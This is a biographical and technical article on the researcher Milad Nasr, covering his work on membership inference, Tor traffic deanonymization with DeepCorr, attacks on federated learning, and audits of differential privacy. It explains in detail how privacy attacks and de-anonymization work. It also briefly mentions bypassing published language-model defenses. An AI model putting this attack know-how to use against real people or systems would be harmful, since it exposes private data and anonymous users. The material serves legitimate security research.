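# Milad Nasr: career and research in machine learning privacy and security

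## Education, posts and collaborators

Milad Nasr is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning systems leak their training data and how their defenses fail. He earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, and was at OpenAI by October 2025. Most of his best-known papers describe attacks. As a student he helped build DeepCorr, which linked users of the anonymity network Tor to the sites they visited. In 2023 he was first author of a paper showing that ChatGPT could be made to repeat passages of its training text, and in 2025 he and thirteen co-authors bypassed twelve published defenses for language models. His less well-known work tests whether mathematical guarantees of privacy hold up in practice.

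Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. If a model was trained on one clinic's patient files, membership alone reveals that someone was a patient there. Memorization means that a model stores training examples closely enough for someone to reproduce them, and training data extraction means recovering those examples from the model. How far an attacker gets depends on access. White-box access means seeing the model's internal parameters, while black-box access means seeing only its outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) further distinguish an attacker who gets the model's numerical score for every possible next word from one who gets only the finished text.

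Models tend to do a little better on examples they have seen, and membership inference uses this to guess whether a record was in the training data. But a low error on one sentence proves little, because some sentences are easy for any model. The strongest attacks get around this by training many "reference models", some with the record and some without it, and checking which set the target model behaves more like. Hayes, Shumailov and fourteen colleagues, including Nasr, trained over 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to try this on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary training, where the model sees each example once, the attack beat guessing but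 stayed below 0.7. When they showed a small model half the data twice instead of all of it once, the figure rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, which is a good reason to distinguish the two terms.

### Isfahan and Amherst

Nasr studied computer engineering at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran from 2011 to 2015. According to his CV, he worked throughout the degree as a network administrator in the university's IT center, where one project was a central login system for more than 5,000 PCs and 20,000 users. The CV also lists him as head of a programming company for the last two years of the degree.

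Nasr began research in fall 2013, in the university's Game Theory and Mechanism Design laboratory under Mohammad Hossein Manshaei. Game theory models a conflict as a set of players who each choose by considering what the others will do, which suits security because attackers and defenders behave that way. His CV lists a 2014 paper with Manshaei and Sadegh Farhang on using such games to design defenses, and a system from the same year for detecting anomalies in network traffic statistics. In his last spring in Isfahan he joined the Stanford Crowd Research Collective, a large collaboration that was designing a crowdsourcing marketplace. His later work in Massachusetts did not build on that project, but it continued to use game theory and traffic statistics.

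Nasr entered the combined master's and doctoral program at Amherst in fall 2015 and joined the Secure, Private Internet group (SPIN) of Amir Houmansadr, who had arrived as an assistant professor a year earlier. Nasr was a close fit for the group because Houmansadr uses game theory and studies how to get around internet censorship and what an observer can learn from encrypted traffic. Nasr wrote his first Amherst paper with Houmansadr alone, and the ACM security conference CCS accepted it in 2016. It applies game theory to decoy routing, in which a cooperating router on the way to a permitted website secretly forwards the user's traffic to a blocked one. Farhang, his co-author from the Isfahan years, also co-wrote a later paper on how to distribute the addresses of anti-censorship servers when some of the people requesting them work for the censor.

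Nasr finished his master's degree in fall 2017 according to his student homepage, but in 2018 according to his CV. The earlier date is probably when he finished the work, since the university gave him an award for his master's project in 2017. He completed his doctorate in 2022. The SPIN Research Group's alumni list has one doctorate for that year, with DeepMind as the next employer, which matches his career path.

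### Internships

Nasr did four internships during his doctorate. His CV gives only their places and dates, but his entry in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, allows some reasonable guesses about what he did there.

In summer 2018 he was at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. The following year he published a paper with Michael Carl Tschantz, a researcher there, on how an advertiser should bid in online auctions if its ads have to reach men and women alike. The work very likely began that summer, because none of his earlier or later research is on this subject.

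Nasr interned in the summer of 2020 at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine learning, had been there since 2018. Their first joint paper, "Adversary Instantiation", dates from January 2021 and measures by experiment how much information a private training method leaks. Given the timing, it probably grew out of the internship.

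Nasr spent summer 2021 at Facebook. A 2022 preprint with Ilya Mironov, Carole-Jean Wu and others from the company, on recommendation systems that learn without gathering everyone's data in one place, appears to have come out of his time there. That fall he returned to Google, this time as an intern at Google Research. In December he and several colleagues, with Carlini as first author, released "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA. For a given record, LiRA estimates how the model's error is distributed when the record is in the training data and when it is not, then determines which distribution makes the observed error more likely. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues, including Nasr, scaled LiRA up to language models and identified its limits.

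### Google and OpenAI

After his doctorate, Nasr joined Google Brain as a researcher. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, where he continued to work.

The merger changed working conditions for at least one of his closest collaborators. In March, Carlini (2025) announced in *Career Update* that he was leaving for Anthropic. He holds that research on the flaws of machine learning "should be open by default", and he wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share this view and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the years. He exempted colleagues and direct managers from the criticism and declined to give specifics. Carlini speaks only for himself and does not mention Nasr, who co-wrote many of his papers in those years and was still listed under Google two months later.

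Nasr seems to have moved to OpenAI between May and October 2025. UMass Amherst AI Security, a seminar at his old university, listed him as a speaker from Google for 14 April. Two preprints from May still place him at Google DeepMind: the membership inference study and a paper on the economics of cybercrime, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. In the latter, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to individual victims instead of looking for one flaw that works on everybody. *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October, lists him at OpenAI. However, authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, so he may have left Google before the May preprints appeared.

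He was still at OpenAI in March 2026, when he and twelve co-authors released a dataset for training models to put the instructions of a service's operator above conflicting text from less trusted sources (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026, *IH-Challenge*). Five months earlier, he had helped break other defenses, some of which also relied on training the model to resist attacks.

### Collaborators

All 33 conference papers that dblp lists for Nasr up to May 2025 have co-authors, and his collaborators changed as he moved. Houmansadr co-wrote ten of the first twelve, which run to the end of 2021. Nasr is first author on eleven of those twelve, a position computer scientists usually give to whoever did most of the work. Houmansadr had worked on traffic analysis and censorship before Nasr came to Amherst.

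Nasr began working on machine learning privacy with Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore, who had led the 2017 paper that introduced membership inference against machine learning models. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr first published together in 2018, on training a model to hide who was in its data. In 2019 they studied white-box attacks and, in a workshop paper, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change the output of a computation.

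Nasr published 21 conference papers between 2022 and May 2025 and is first author on four of them. Matthew Jagielski is a co-author on thirteen, Carlini on twelve and Florian Tramèr on ten, and all three are often on the same paper. Nasr is last author on three papers from 2024. That position often goes to the person who supervised the work, though author order is weak evidence about any single paper. Nearly all of Nasr's papers up to 2022 went to security conferences, but from 2023, thirteen of nineteen went to ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR, the three large machine learning conferences.

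Carlini worked with Nasr in both periods, and they were already publishing together while Nasr was a student. Their joint work covers most of what an attacker might want from a model, namely its training data, part of its parameters, or output that its makers had tried to prevent. Tramèr joined them with the LiRA paper at the end of 2021. Jagielski worked at Google DeepMind on the team of Andreas Terzis, who also co-wrote several of the papers. Jagielski describes his field as security, privacy and memorization, and he is also interested in data poisoning and model stealing. That range probably explains why he is a co-author more often than anyone else in these years.

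Thomas Steinke began publishing with Nasr in 2023, mainly on differential privacy. Several of their papers are about privacy auditing, which means attacking a training procedure to estimate the minimum amount it leaks. One paper, by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, showed how to do an audit with a single training run, where earlier methods had needed many.

Katherine Lee and Christopher Choquette-Choo first co-wrote a paper with Nasr in October 2022, on memorization in language models. They argued that blocking word-for-word repetition of training text gives a false sense of privacy. Both later co-wrote the ChatGPT extraction paper. Choquette-Choo's career has since been similar to Nasr's. According to *Christopher Choquette Choo*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he worked at Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind, where he led privacy and security evaluations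 for its frontier models, and is now on the alignment team at OpenAI. He also co-wrote *IH-Challenge*.

Nasr and Houmansadr began publishing with Prateek Mittal of Princeton in 2021, while Nasr was a student, at first on defenses against membership inference. Nasr and Mittal were still writing together in 2025, by then on privacy audits of language models.

The group around Carlini has also kept working together after its members stopped sharing an employer. *The Attacker Moves Second* has authors at three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Tramèr at ETH Zürich.

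### Honors and talks

Nasr's most prominent individual honor is a 2019 Google PhD Fellowship. Kim (2019), in *Announcement of the 2019 Fellowship Awardees*, lists him as one of four fellows under "Privacy and Security" and says the program had supported 450 students since 2009. In 2017, Amherst gave him its Outstanding Graduate Student Award for his master's project. According to his CV, he placed eighth in Iran's 2015 national entrance examination for master's study in computer engineering (AI track) and ranked among the top three of sixty students in his year of the program he attended there.

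DeepCorr, which Nasr wrote with Alireza Bahramali and Houmansadr, was a finalist in the CSAW applied research competition in 2019. "Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning", which he wrote with seven co-authors, won a best paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2023.

The CV also lists six invited talks. Nasr spoke on traffic analysis at the University of Connecticut in fall 2018. He gave a talk titled "Membership Leakage Through Deep Learning Models" in Boston a year later and at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2020. His three talks in 2021, at the University of Toronto, Facebook and Oracle, were all about "Adversary Instantiation". Only the titles are available, without recordings or transcripts. They show when his interests shifted from networks to models and then to privacy guarantees, but not his opinions. The schedule for the Amherst seminar of April 2025 lists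 his topic as still to be decided.

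## Doctoral research on network traffic and membership privacy

### Censorship circumvention

Nasr's first doctoral papers were about reaching websites that a government has blocked. One way to do this is decoy routing, but a censor who learns which networks host decoy routers can send its citizens' traffic around them. This makes some connections slower or more expensive and puts parts of the internet out of reach. Researchers disagreed on whether censors could tolerate this disruption, and they had tested only some ways of placing the routers and some ways of avoiding them. *Game of Decoys*, which Nasr published with Houmansadr in 2016, modeled the conflict as a game and looked for each side's best strategy. In one version, an organization with a fixed budget pays networks to host decoys, and the censor decides route by route whether avoiding them is worth the disruption. In simulations,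 the resulting placements did much better than the rules of thumb from earlier work.

According to his CV, Nasr also began working in 2017 on MassBrowser, software that relies on volunteers to help users get around censorship, and published it with Hadi Zolfaghari and Houmansadr in 2020.

### DeepCorr

Tor hides who is talking to whom by encrypting traffic in layers and passing it through a chain of relays, so that no single relay can learn both where the traffic comes from and where it is going. But people use Tor for ordinary browsing, which has to be fast, so the relays do not disguise the timing of packets. Someone who watches both ends of a connection can link the user to the website by comparing the traffic going in with the traffic coming out, a technique called flow correlation. An observer can do this by running relays or by tapping the networks that carry Tor traffic.

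In practice the comparison is hard, because congestion in Tor delays packets unpredictably and relays often split and repackage them. RAPTOR, the best earlier system, used a standard statistical measure of correlation. It needed about 100 MB of traffic from each connection, recorded over five minutes, to match just 50 connections. Most website visits are much shorter than five minutes. For *DeepCorr*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) instead trained a neural network to recognize how Tor alters traffic.

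DeepCorr takes one flow recorded at the entrance to Tor and one recorded at the exit. It represents each flow as four lists of numbers, which give the gaps between packets and the sizes of the packets in each direction. The first layer of the network compares matching lists from the two ends, such as the gaps between outgoing packets. The second layer combines timing with size, and the remaining layers estimate the probability that both flows belong to the same connection. The training data had 199 mismatched pairs for every genuine one. Because the network learns how Tor distorts traffic in general, it linked users to websites about as well when the sites and chains of relays were new as when they were in its training data.

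To collect data, Nasr and colleagues visited the 50,000 most popular websites over Tor, using 1,000 chains of relays. They used half of these connections for training and half for testing. They recorded the traffic entering Tor on their own machines and sent the traffic leaving it through their own proxy server, so they collected nothing from other Tor users. SPIN offers the code and dataset on its website.

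DeepCorr reached an accuracy of 96%, against 4% for RAPTOR, when both systems saw 900 packets of each flow (roughly 900 KB). To make the comparison fair, the team used the RAPTOR paper's rule of matching each flow with its single best candidate. They also ran a test they considered more realistic and harder, in which a system could flag any number of pairs. On that test, with 300 packets and a false positive rate of one in a thousand, DeepCorr found about 80% of the true pairs, while earlier methods found less than 5%. With 450 packets it found 95%. The DeepCorr paper was one of seven finalists behind three prizewinners in the US-Canada round at CSAW (2019).

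A false positive rate of one in a thousand is still a problem for anyone watching a large network. The test set had about 25,000 connections, so each entering flow would have roughly 25 false matches alongside its true one. This was the main objection to DeepCorr in *DeepCoFFEA*, a 2022 paper by Oh, Yang and colleagues. In their test on 2,093 connections, DeepCorr identified 81.7% of the true pairs with a false positive rate of 0.16%, yet only about one in five of the pairs it flagged was genuine. DeepCorr was also slow because it had to run the whole neural network on every possible pair. Testing 10,000 flows took five and a half days on one graphics processor. Since conditions on Tor change, an attacker also has to retrain it every three to four weeks.

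Their own system, DeepCoFFEA, uses one neural network to condense each entering flow into a short list of numbers and another to do the same for exiting flows. Comparing these lists takes little computing. DeepCoFFEA also cuts each flow into 11 overlapping time windows and accepts a match only if at least nine of them agree, which removes most of the chance matches. Among 10,000 flows, at a false positive rate of one in ten thousand, it found 85% of the true pairs, compared with 8% for DeepCorr, and took about a hundredth of the time. Oh and colleagues also tried a 2017 method that Nasr, Houmansadr and Arya Mazumdar had designed for ordinary network noise, which compresses flows before comparing them. They found it of no use on Tor. DeepCorr greatly reduced how much traffic an observer needs, and DeepCoFFEA later made the attack plausible on a large scale.

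As a countermeasure, Nasr and colleagues proposed that all Tor relays disguise their traffic patterns. Tor already had software that could do this between users in censored countries and their first relay. A version that alters packet timing cut DeepCorr's detection rate to about 10%. However, the researchers trained DeepCorr on only 400 connections for this test, to avoid overloading the few servers that offer the software, so a real attacker would do better. Disguising all traffic would also make Tor slower and more expensive to run.

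### A defense against membership inference

DeepCorr is a neural network that distinguishes matching pairs of flows from mismatched ones. Membership inference is a similar task, in which a network distinguishes a model's training records from other records. In his work with Shokri and Houmansadr, Nasr first used such a network as part of a defense.

In 2018 there were two main ways to protect a model. Standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training records much better than new ones, helped somewhat but guaranteed nothing. Differential privacy came with a guarantee, but it often made large models much less accurate. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, wanted a guarantee at a lower price, and only against attackers who see nothing but the model's outputs. They trained the model,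 a classifier, together with an attacker that tries to spot its training records. The objective is:

$$\min_f \left( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_{f,D,D'}(h) \right)$$

Here *f* is the classifier and *L* is its average error on the training set *D*. The attacker *h* is a second neural network. It receives a record, the correct label and the classifier's output, and estimates the probability that the record is in *D*. For comparison it also gets records from a reference set *D′*, which come from the same population but which the classifier does not learn to classify. *G* is the attacker's gain:

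$$G_{f,D,D'}(h) = \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log h(x,y,f(x)) + \frac{1}{2|D'|}\sum_{(x',y')\in D'} \log\big(1-h(x',y',f(x'))\big)$$

The gain is high when the attacker assigns high probabilities to members and low ones to non-members. Training alternates between the two networks, with several steps that update the attacker to increase its gain, then one step that updates the classifier to reduce both its own error and the attacker's gain. The weight λ sets the importance of privacy relative to accuracy in the classifier's training.

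This is a min-max game, because the classifier minimizes what the attacker maximizes. The same mathematics underlies generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. Nasr and colleagues used known results about those networks to argue that, if both the classifier and the attacker are powerful enough, the game ends with outputs that look the same for members and non-members, so the best attack is no better than random guessing. They concluded that their method guarantees privacy against the strongest attack of this kind.

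The experiments seemed to support this. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping histories that the classifier sorts into 100 types of customer, the defense lowered the attacker's accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier's accuracy on new data fell from 80.1% to 76.5%. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the attacker's accuracy fell from 63% to 51% and the classifier's from 51.9% to 47.5%. Two image classifiers lost 1.1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. A standard technique against overfitting could also lower the attacker's accuracy on Purchase100 to 50.6%, but the classifier was then right only 32.1% of the time.

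The defense needs many reference records to work well. With 1,000 of them instead of 20,000, the attack on Purchase100 still succeeded 59.2% of the time. The training set also had 20,000 records, so the data owner had to set aside as many records as the classifier was trained on.

### White-box attacks and federated learning

The defense assumes that the attacker cannot see inside the model. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr asked how much more an attacker learns with white-box access. They found that the obvious approach, looking at what each layer of the network computes for a given record, adds almost nothing to what the final output already reveals.

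Gradients were more useful. A record's gradient gives the direction and amount by which each of the model's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on that record. Training repeatedly makes such changes for the records in the training set, which pushes their gradients toward zero. A record the model has never seen usually still has a larger gradient. A big network has millions of parameters, often far more than it has training records, so this difference can remain even if the network predicts well on new data. The attacker computes the gradients for a record and gives them to another neural network, which estimates whether the record was in the training set.

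The main target was a DenseNet image classifier that other people had trained and published, which was 82% accurate on new images. Using gradients raised the attack's accuracy from 67.7% to 74.3%. The introduction gives the lower figure as 54.5%, which would triple the improvement. That number also appears in the paper on the defense, for a different and less accurate DenseNet, and was probably carried over by mistake. On Purchase100 and Texas100, the improvement was between five and six points. These attackers had the advantage of already knowing a large part of the training set (half of it for DenseNet) and had to identify the rest. An attacker who knew no members still reached 71.2% on DenseNet.

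White-box access is normal in federated learning, in which many parties train one model without sharing their data. Each party repeatedly downloads the current parameters, trains on its own records and uploads the result to a central server, which averages the uploads. The server receives every party's upload, while participants receive only the averages.

A passive attacker only observes the training. In an experiment with four participants training DenseNet, a passive server identified members with 79.2% accuracy and a passive participant with 72.2%. Late rounds of training were far more revealing than early ones because, by the late rounds, the model has learned the general patterns and is fitting individual records.

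An active attacker changes the parameters so that the model does worse on the record in question, then sends them out as a normal update. If another party has that record, its own training quickly reverses the damage; otherwise the gradient stays large. This raised the attack's accuracy to 76.7% for a participant and 82.1% for the server. The server can also cut a victim off from everyone else's updates, so that the victim's model reflects only its own data. Using both methods together, the server reached 87.3%.

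Attacks by a participant are much less accurate in larger groups. On another image classifier, a passive participant's accuracy fell from 89% with two parties to 67.2% with five. Nasr and colleagues did not test larger groups, so their results apply better to a few hospitals sharing a model than to a system spread over thousands of phones. A dishonest server is a more serious threat because it can target one participant no matter how many others take part.

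### The re-evaluation

Researchers also began using attacks like these to measure risk. *ML Privacy Meter* (2020) describes a tool that rates a model's privacy by how accurately an attacker can identify its training records. But a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), Song and Mittal argued that this had happened with adversarial regularization, the defense from 2018.

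They replaced the attacking neural network with simple rules. Under one rule, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence in the correct answer exceeds a threshold, which is set separately for each class. To set the thresholds, the attacker trains a substitute model with the same defense and checks its outputs on its own training records. They also compared the defense with early stopping, which ends ordinary training before the model has memorized as much. The table gives the results of their most successful rule against each model.

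| Dataset and training | Accuracy on new data | Original attack | Simple rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase100, no defense | 80.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100, adversarial regularization | 76.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 76.4% | not tested | 59.2% |
| Texas100, no defense | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Texas100, adversarial regularization | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
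| Texas100, early stopping | 47.9% | not tested | 59.5% |

The defense reduces attack accuracy from about 67% to about 59%, but early stopping does equally well at a similar model accuracy and needs no reference set. The defense also made some records easier to identify. On the defended Purchase100 model, Song and Mittal could pick out 0.2% of the members, about 40 records, with 83% of their guesses correct. They could not identify any members of the undefended model that reliably. So few records have little effect on the average attack accuracy. MemGuard, another group's defense that adds noise to a model's outputs, did worse, with attack accuracy rising from the reported 50% to between 69% and 74%.

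The claimed guarantee does not hold, because the mathematics assumes the strongest possible attacker, whereas in the experiments the classifier learned to fool one particular neural network. Even the simple rule of guessing "member" whenever the model gets the answer right outperforms that network. The rule's accuracy depends only on how often the model is right on training records and on new ones. With the 2018 paper's figures for Purchase100 (92.2% and 76.5%), it is about 58%. Nasr and colleagues had warned in that paper that a defense built around one attack will eventually be broken.

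The white-box results also look weaker after the re-evaluation. With the simple rules, an attacker who sees only the outputs of DenseNet reaches 73.7%, close to the 74.3% achieved with gradients. The difference on Texas100 is just as small, and gradients keep a clear lead, of almost six points, only on Purchase100. Most of the apparent advantage of gradients on DenseNet and Texas100 therefore came from comparing them with a weak black-box attack. Song and Mittal made this comparison only for finished models, so it does not cover the active attacks on federated learning, in which the attacker influences the training.

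Nasr's CV lists Song and Mittal, who had criticized his earlier defense, among his co-authors on a new defense in 2022.

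## Testing the guarantees of differentially private training

### The guarantee

Adversarial regularization, Nasr's defense from 2018, protected a model only against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Differential privacy provably limits what any attacker can learn. From 2021, Nasr and his co-authors tested how close real attacks get to that limit and whether private training software enforces it.

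A randomized algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here *M* is the training procedure and its output is the model. Leaving δ aside, one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1, 55 for ε = 4 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8. The δ term, often 0.00001, allows for rare outcomes that exceed this limit.

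At each step, ordinary training takes a random batch of records, computes a gradient for each and adjusts the model by the average gradient. DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, first clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, so that no single record can move the model far. It then adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve and scaled to that length, to hide whether a particular record was in the batch.

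Each training step leaks a little information about the data, so the proof has to add up the leakage over the whole run. Simple addition gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Since 2016, researchers have found tighter ways to bound the total, and they can now prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

### From an attack to a number

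The proof gives the most that training can leak. An audit gives a minimum, because whatever an attack finds out must have leaked. Suppose an attacker tries membership inference on one record, and let *S* be all the models for which the attacker answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the model falls in *S* with a probability equal to the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition and solving for ε gives:

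$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An attack with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.01, at δ = 0.00001, shows that ε is at least ln(49.999), or about 3.9. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake. The attack would not contradict a claim of ε = 8, though a better attack might.

The auditor estimates both rates by training many models, and small samples make the estimates unreliable. With 100 models trained on the record and 100 trained without it, an FPR of 0.01 means a single false positive, which could easily be due to chance. Auditors therefore compute confidence intervals and use the low end for the TPR and the high end for the FPR. At 95% confidence, the example then shows only that ε is at least about 2.0. With 1,000 models of each kind, this lower bound rises to about 3.2.

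### Six attackers

Many researchers believed DP-SGD leaks much less than the proofs allow, and some trained models with an ε as high as 100,000 on that assumption. Their reason was that the proof covers an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can insert any gradient, while most real attackers see only the finished model. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) built six attackers of increasing strength in *Adversary Instantiation* to find out which of these powers matter.

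| Attacker | What the attacker chooses | What the attacker sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access | nothing; the extra record is random | outputs of the finished model |
| Static poison | one record, designed to stand out | the finished model |
| Intermediate poison | one record, designed to stand out | the model after every step |
| Adaptive poison | a new record at every step | the model after every step |
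| Gradient attack | a gradient | the model after every step |
| Dataset attack | a gradient and all the other data | the model after every step |

In each trial, one algorithm prepares two datasets that differ in one record, the trainer secretly trains on one of them, and a second algorithm guesses which. The team ran most experiments 1,000 times. With that many trials, even an attacker who guessed correctly every time could show an ε of only 5.60.

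The API attacker did poorly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it recognized 1.7% of members and wrongly flagged 0.2% of non-members when the proven ε was 4. Those rates would give an ε of about 2.1 at face value, but only 0.31 after allowing for chance. A specially designed record leaked more than a random one. Seeing the intermediate models hardly helped unless the attacker could also change the record at each step. On the Purchase shopping data, with a proven ε of 2, changing the record raised the measured ε from 0.25 to 0.37.

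The dataset attack reached an epsilon of 3.6, against a proven upper bound of 4, but under conditions nobody would use in practice. The attacker labels random inputs with the untrained model's predictions so that they produce no gradient, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the noise cannot change the model. Only the noise then hides the inserted gradient. The experiment is fair because differential privacy has to hold for any data and any settings.

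A tighter privacy analysis alone therefore cannot push the proven ε for DP-SGD much lower. Stronger guarantees require either a different algorithm or assuming a weaker attacker. In federated learning, a participant can see intermediate models and send manipulated gradients, so it would be unwise to count on more privacy than the proven ε guarantees. If a developer releases only the finished model, the actual privacy may well be better than the guarantee, but a few failed attacks cannot prove that.

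The experiments did not settle how much the artificial dataset contributed. In their conclusion, Nasr and colleagues called it only marginally more effective than ordinary data. But a 2023 follow-up paper reported that the earlier experiment with inserted gradients had found an ε of less than 1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 data, compared with a proven ε of 8. The gap means either that ordinary data gave real protection or that the attack was too weak.

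### The likelihood ratio attack

Most research on membership inference at the time reported average accuracy. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien, Nasr and colleagues argued that this was the wrong measure. They compared two hypothetical attacks that have the same average accuracy, although only the first threatens anyone's privacy. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for everybody.

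The simplest real membership inference attack, which guesses "member" when the model's error on a record is low, had the same problem. On a CIFAR-10 classifier it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack could often recognize non-members but was useless for identifying members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

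Their own attack, LiRA, usually takes 256 reference models, half of them trained with the record and half without. For each one, the attacker notes the confidence *p* that the model assigns to the correct answer and converts it to φ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then fits one curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not. The score for the target model is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the value observed:

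$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\varphi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}))}{p(\varphi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}))}$$

If the score is above a threshold, the attacker answers "member". Fitting the bell curves reduces the number of reference models the attacker needs. Counting outcomes would take at least 1,000 models to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, but a few hundred are enough to estimate a curve's mean and variance.

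At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The rules that Song and Mittal had used to expose the weakness of adversarial regularization found 0.1% and 1.4%. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs much less, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.5% for the rules. The difference is clearer in the audit formula, where finding 8.4% of members at that false positive rate corresponds to an ε of about 4.4, while an attack that is right 60% of the time on both members and non-members gives only 0.4.

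Adding gradient information to LiRA improved its average performance but not its performance at low false positive rates, which further weakens the case for Nasr's white-box attacks of 2018. However, Carlini and colleagues listed Nasr's earlier defense, adversarial regularization, among the "broken" defenses worth re-examining, because researchers had only shown that they failed on average.

LiRA is still the benchmark for attackers who see only a model's outputs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) adds a way to predict LiRA's success with little compute, by comparing the model's error on new data with its error on the training data.

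### Auditing with two training runs

Most developers cannot run an audit that requires training thousands of models. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues reduced the number of training runs to about two by using their knowledge of DP-SGD.

The general formula works for any private algorithm, but it has to allow for strange ones that leak only in very rare cases, and an auditor needs a huge number of trials to observe those. The noise in DP-SGD follows a bell curve. If adult heights follow a bell curve, a few hundred measurements are enough to estimate how many people are taller than 2.10 meters, even if nobody in the sample is. In the same way, the auditor can treat the attack as telling apart two bell curves of equal width, one with the record and one without, and estimate the distance μ between them:

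$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR})$$

FNR is the share of members the attack misses, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The auditor again uses cautious estimates of both rates, then converts μ into ε. In one test, this gave a nearly exact value from 1,000 observations, while the general formula needed 100 million.

The observations also take less computation, because they come from individual training steps instead of finished models. At each step, the auditor draws two batches and adds a "canary" to one of them, an artificial example made to be easy to detect. Here the canary is a gradient that is zero everywhere except in one position. After clipping and noise, the auditor measures how strongly each batch's summed gradient points in the canary's direction. A run of 2,500 steps gives 5,000 measurements. The auditor then uses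 known results about how leakage adds up to calculate the leakage for the whole run from the leakage for one step.

On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 8, the audit measured values between 5.80 and 7.12, depending on the network and the statistical method. Results were similar on shopping data and on images made of random pixels. Ordinary data therefore gives little protection against an attacker with this much access, and the low values from 2021 were mostly due to a weak attack. But the higher figures come from a Bayesian method, and Nasr and colleagues doubted whether it always gives a valid lower bound.

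The audit can also find programming errors. The team put three typical mistakes into software that claimed an ε of 1.27:

- The program clipped the average of the gradients instead of each gradient separately. Older audits noticed a violation but measured less than 10, which suggests that some privacy was left. The new one measured more than 35.
- The program could produce only 100 different noise patterns. Two of the older methods missed this. A similar mistake had appeared in an official example for JAX, Google's machine learning library.
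- The program added too little noise. The new audit noticed when the true ε was 1.57, while the older ones missed it even at 2.17.

An audit of single steps cannot detect every error. For example, it would probably miss a bias in how the program chooses its batches.

The savings also depend on the attacker observing the training. For an attacker who sees only the finished model, the team still had to train 2,000 models, and the highest measured ε was about 1.6, against a proven ε of 8. Random images revealed no measurable leakage. The team also tested clipping without noise, which had considerably weakened LiRA in the 2021 experiments. In the audit it gave almost no protection, with measured values from 23.4 to 41.0 out of a possible 44.0. The two results are compatible because LiRA's figures cover ordinary photographs and the audit used blank or mislabeled ones, so clipping may hide typical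 records while leaving unusual ones exposed.

### Auditing with one training run

Testing one canary at a time is wasteful, since a single training run could include thousands. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, then train the model once. They rank the canaries by how strongly the model seems to have learned them. The auditor guesses that the highest-ranked were in the training data and the lowest-ranked were not, and makes no guess about those in the middle.

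Before training, each canary has an even chance of being included. If the algorithm is private with δ = 0, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. The chance of correctly guessing whether a canary was included is therefore at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. An auditor who guesses correctly more often than that has evidence that ε is larger.

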